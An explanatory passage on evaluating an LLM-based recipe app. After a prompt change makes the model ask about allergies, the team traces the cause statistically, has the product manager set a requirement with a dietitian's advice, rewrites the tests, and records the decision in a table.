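Suppose the recipe team adds a line to its prompt telling the model to take care with allergies. That night, the test that asks for a vegetarian dinner from eggs, rice and spinach fails because it checks for the words "fried rice" and the model replied, "Does anyone have allergies?"

The developer on duty reads the full record and finds no error in the code. She runs the request ten times with each prompt. Six of the replies to the new prompt include a question about allergies, and none of the replies to the old one do. If the prompt made no difference, all six would come from the new prompt only about 0.5% of the time, so the new line is almost certainly the cause. But no requirement covers questions, so she marks the reply "undecided" and sends it to the product manager, who sets the requirements and has two days to answer.

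The product manager consults the team's dietitian, who points out that a wrong guess could make somebody seriously ill. Users who have already listed their allergies have written to say they hate being asked again. The product manager decides that the app may ask about allergies once if it has no allergy information for the user, and must otherwise suggest a dish immediately. The app had no allergy information for the test user, so the reply was acceptable and the test was wrong to reject it.

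The developer replaces the word-based check with two tests, one for a user with saved allergy information and one for a user without. She tries them on replies with known verdicts. The omelette passes both, the chicken fried rice fails both, and the question about allergies passes only for the user without saved information. With the new tests, she then finds that the app still questions some users whose allergies it knows. She adds the saved information to the prompt, and the fault doesn't appear in the next 30 runs. Since 30 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%, she keeps the test in the nightly set.

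| Entry | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Date and versions | 3 December, prompt 14, and the exact model version |
| Output | "Does anyone have allergies?" |
| First verdict | Failed the word check; undecided after review |
| Decision | Acceptable if the app has no allergy information for the user, otherwise wrong |
| Decided by | Product manager, advised by the dietitian |
| Reason | A wrong guess could cause serious illness, but repeated questions annoy users |
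| Changes | Two new tests; prompt now includes saved allergies |
| Result | No repeated questions in 30 runs; change kept |
| Reconsider if | The app starts planning meals for guests |

The last entry is included because the decision relies on the user's saved allergies. If the team later adds a feature for dinner parties, the app won't have the guests' allergies on file, and a rule against asking about them could put the guests at risk.
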